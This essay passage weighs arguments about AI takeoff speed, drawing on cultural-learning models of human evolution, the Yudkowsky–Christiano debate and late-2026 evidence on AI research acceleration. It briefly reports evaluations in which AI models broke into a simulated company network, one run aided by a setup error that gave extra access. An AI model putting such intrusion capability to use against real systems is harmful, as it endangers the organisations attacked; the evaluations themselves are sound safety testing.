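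Apes also seem to do little to help others learn. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) finds little evidence of explicit teaching, since adults mostly just tolerate young ones watching them. Kalan and Tennie, however, cite research in which chimpanzees helped a learner even though it put them at a disadvantage, which Kalan and Tennie count as teaching. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes the main differences between humans and other primates as differences in mechanism, such as how accurately they imitate, and in scale, such as how often they invent things and how fast inventions spread.

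### Why the gain might come only once

If the difference is mostly one of degree, we need to explain why it had such a large effect. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the average number of attempts up to the first failure is

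$$L = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

*L* is 10 when *p* is 90 percent and 20 when *p* is 95 percent. But accurate copying isn't enough to produce technology. Whiten and Rutz mention an estimate that house finches copied their songs with more than 99.9 percent accuracy over 44 years, which would make *L* more than 1,000. Finches have no technology because one song doesn't help a bird invent the next.

A simple model combines copying with invention. Suppose a group has *K* techniques. Each generation passes on a share *p* of them, invents one technique from scratch, and invents others by building on those it already has, at a rate of *r* per existing technique. The next generation then has

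$$K_{\text{next}} = pK + rK + 1$$

If *r* is 4 percent, the results are:

| Share of techniques passed on | What happens in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | levels off at 17 techniques |
| 95% | levels off at 100 techniques |
| 97% | grows by 1% per generation without limit |
| 99% | grows by 3% per generation without limit |

A modest improvement in copying, from 90 to 97 percent, separates a group that will never have more than 17 techniques from one whose technology keeps growing. The threshold is at 96 percent, where new techniques built on old ones exactly replace those the group forgets. Once a lineage has crossed it, better copying makes growth faster but doesn't cause another change of the same kind. The model could also explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for over a million years, if their makers were below the threshold.

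Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* uses the same idea to argue that the human jump won't recur in AI. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. He estimates that even if culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of the learning that would otherwise be lost at death, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

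These numbers are very rough, partly because a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool are different kinds of thing. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times as fast as genetic evolution, so Pope's conclusion that culture removed an enormous bottleneck is fairly safe.

AI development has no bottleneck of that size. Developers put most of their computing power into training large models, and they keep the results. Language models also learn from human writing, so they begin with much of the culture that our ancestors had to build up. Pope notes that developers do train each new model from scratch, but argues that they lose little by doing so, because each model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the newest one.

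Pope's argument rules out a repeat of one cause, but other thresholds may exist. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems speed up AI research, or if they gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists could. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the change that culture produced in humans.

Individual intelligence also matters in the cultural explanation. In the model, a group that passes on 95 percent of its techniques can cross the threshold without copying any better if its members become inventive enough to raise *r* from 4 to 6 percent. Smarter individuals and better social learning could each have started the growth, and both probably contributed.

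### Yudkowsky's replies

In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky comments on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Most of his comments also apply to Pope's later argument.

Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees can't do what we do because their minds aren't general enough. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can also design nuclear power plants. He asks why no other primate can drive a car with even ten times the accident rate of a human driver. This is a good objection to a purely cultural explanation, since apes raised by people have absorbed very little human culture despite plenty of contact with it. The human brain must differ in some way that lets us use culture, but the objection doesn't show whether that difference lies in reasoning, language or a talent for learning from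 others.

He also argues that evolution can't have changed very many genes after the split, yet humans became better at a huge range of tasks. There must therefore be mind designs where a small change produces a large gain in ability: "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Why the change evolved doesn't matter, because the possibility exists either way. But if the change mainly improved learning from others, much of the gain came from the culture it made possible. AI developers are unlikely to get the same gain again, because their systems already learn from human culture.

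Yudkowsky's most important reply for AI is that small improvements can have sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it is about 22,000 times stronger. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold when AI systems become good enough at improving AI. Humanity has already crossed the cultural threshold, but that doesn't rule out this one.

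How fast change happens beyond such a threshold depends on how long each round takes. Neutrons in a chain reaction complete thousands of rounds in moments. In the cultural model, a group's technology grows 1 percent per generation and takes about 1,700 years to double. For AI, the speed depends on how much each round of research improves the systems that carry out the next one and on how long a round takes when it involves large experiments, and the human example provides no estimate of either.

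### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano offers a different explanation for the jump, which doesn't depend on whether brains or culture mattered more. Evolution favours whatever helps an individual have more offspring, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on, even if the group eventually gains a great deal. So evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Once conditions changed and these abilities started to help individuals reproduce, they could improve quickly because evolution had barely selected for them before. AI developers aim for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to rise much more steadily.

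Suppose a mind's usefulness is its skill at reasoning multiplied by its skill at learning from others. Both skills start at 1, and each unit of effort raises one of them by 1. Evolution puts its first 50 units into reasoning, which helps with finding food, and the rest into learning from others. An AI developer splits the effort equally between the two from the start.

| Effort so far | Usefulness under evolution | Usefulness under a developer |
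| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 | 36 |
| 30 | 31 | 256 |
| 50 | 51 | 676 |
| 60 | 561 | 961 |
| 70 | 1,071 | 1,296 |

Over the last 20 units, usefulness rises 21-fold under evolution but less than twofold under the developer. The two skills are equally easy to improve in both cases, so the jump comes entirely from the order in which evolution improved them.

The steady progress Christiano expects would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He expects world economic output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades.

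Yudkowsky objects that this explanation assumes smooth progress is normal and then finds an excuse for the one big exception. He wants a specific account of how returns on intelligence would look under different selection. That demand is fair, and the table shows only that such an account is possible, but Yudkowsky hasn't measured those returns either.

Ngo objects that AI developers could also neglect something important. In the example, a developer who overlooked learning from others for the first 50 units would get the same jump as evolution. Ngo points out that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers also don't fully understand the networks they train, and may train them on tasks that are easy to measure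 instead of the ones that matter.

Overlooking a useful idea could matter more as computing power grows. If the idea only substitutes for more computing power, steady growth in computing smooths out the effect of finding it. But if the idea makes all the available computing power more effective, finding it late causes a bigger jump in capability. Ngo thinks AI used to be closer to the first case and may now be closer to the second.

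He is also unsure why other species lack advanced cultural skills. He gives a 45 percent chance that the main reason is that selection didn't directly favour those skills, which would support Christiano. He gives a 40 percent chance that the skills are of little use without better general and social abilities, and a 15 percent chance that they are too complex for other species to acquire. Either of the last two explanations would make a faster takeoff more likely, since AI might also gain a lot at once when it acquires the missing abilities.

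There are several possible replies to Ngo. He mentions AI Impacts research suggesting that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even though those fields must have overlooked big ideas too. People can also make up for an AI's missing skills, so a system can be useful well before it can do a whole job alone, whereas an animal has to survive with the abilities it has. Finally, developers can learn from the human example, though Ngo replies that they have so far learned little from it about how intelligence works.

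Rohin Shah answers Ngo that Christiano's argument is about what evolution selected for, not how clever evolution was. He compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. A chart of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on something else. He thinks even clumsy developers should make fairly steady progress as long as they keep judging AI systems by how useful they are.

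Shah is probably right about most small oversights, because developers who measure usefulness will notice when it stops improving. His answer works less well for an idea nobody thinks to try. Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI, but that standard is very demanding, and Christiano's forecast could still be right if people missed a few of those changes.

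### How AI has passed through the human range

By late 2026, AI had matched or surpassed human experts on many tasks, so we can compare these expectations with what happened. Progress looks smooth on some measures and abrupt on others.

Skill at choosing experiments is one of the smoother cases. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Even at this steady rate, AI goes from half as efficient as the best human attempt to twice as efficient in only six months.

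Progress has also been uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If one missing ingredient separated weak AI from general intelligence, we might expect such abilities to arrive together. The uneven results fit Christiano's view better, though a single ingredient could still produce them if it combined with skills that were already uneven.

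Other results look like jumps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

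Smooth improvement can produce results like these. If a break-in takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 4 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 74 percent. Open problems in mathematics are also a biased sample, because people have already solved the easier ones. A steadily improving system will solve almost none of them until it passes the best mathematicians, and then it may solve many quickly. Yudkowsky is therefore right that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects, but they aren't evidence of a sudden change in the underlying ability.

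METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined internal data at Anthropic and estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This looks like the first of Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff. It is not the jump Ngo worries about, in which researchers suddenly find a simple idea that everyone had missed.

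A doubling of the pace is large, but far smaller than the 100,000-fold change Pope attributes to culture. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that self-improving AI would either stall or take off very fast. But people still took part in the research, so AI was not yet improving itself alone, and a system just below a threshold can look much like one that will never reach it. We can't tell from the record so far whether there is such a threshold or how close AI is to it.

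It also hasn't settled the economic forecasts. World output hasn't yet doubled within four years or within one, so Christiano's prediction about which would happen first remains open. Yudkowsky expected slow adoption and regulation to keep the economy on its usual course until very late. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation of slow adoption, but it would also fit a slow start to the growth Christiano predicts.

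The AI record also can't show why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Language models had human culture from the start, so their progress doesn't test what happens when a species first becomes able to accumulate it. The most useful evidence for the dispute about takeoff would be measurements of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, with computing power and human effort held constant. METR's assessment is relevant to part of this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.
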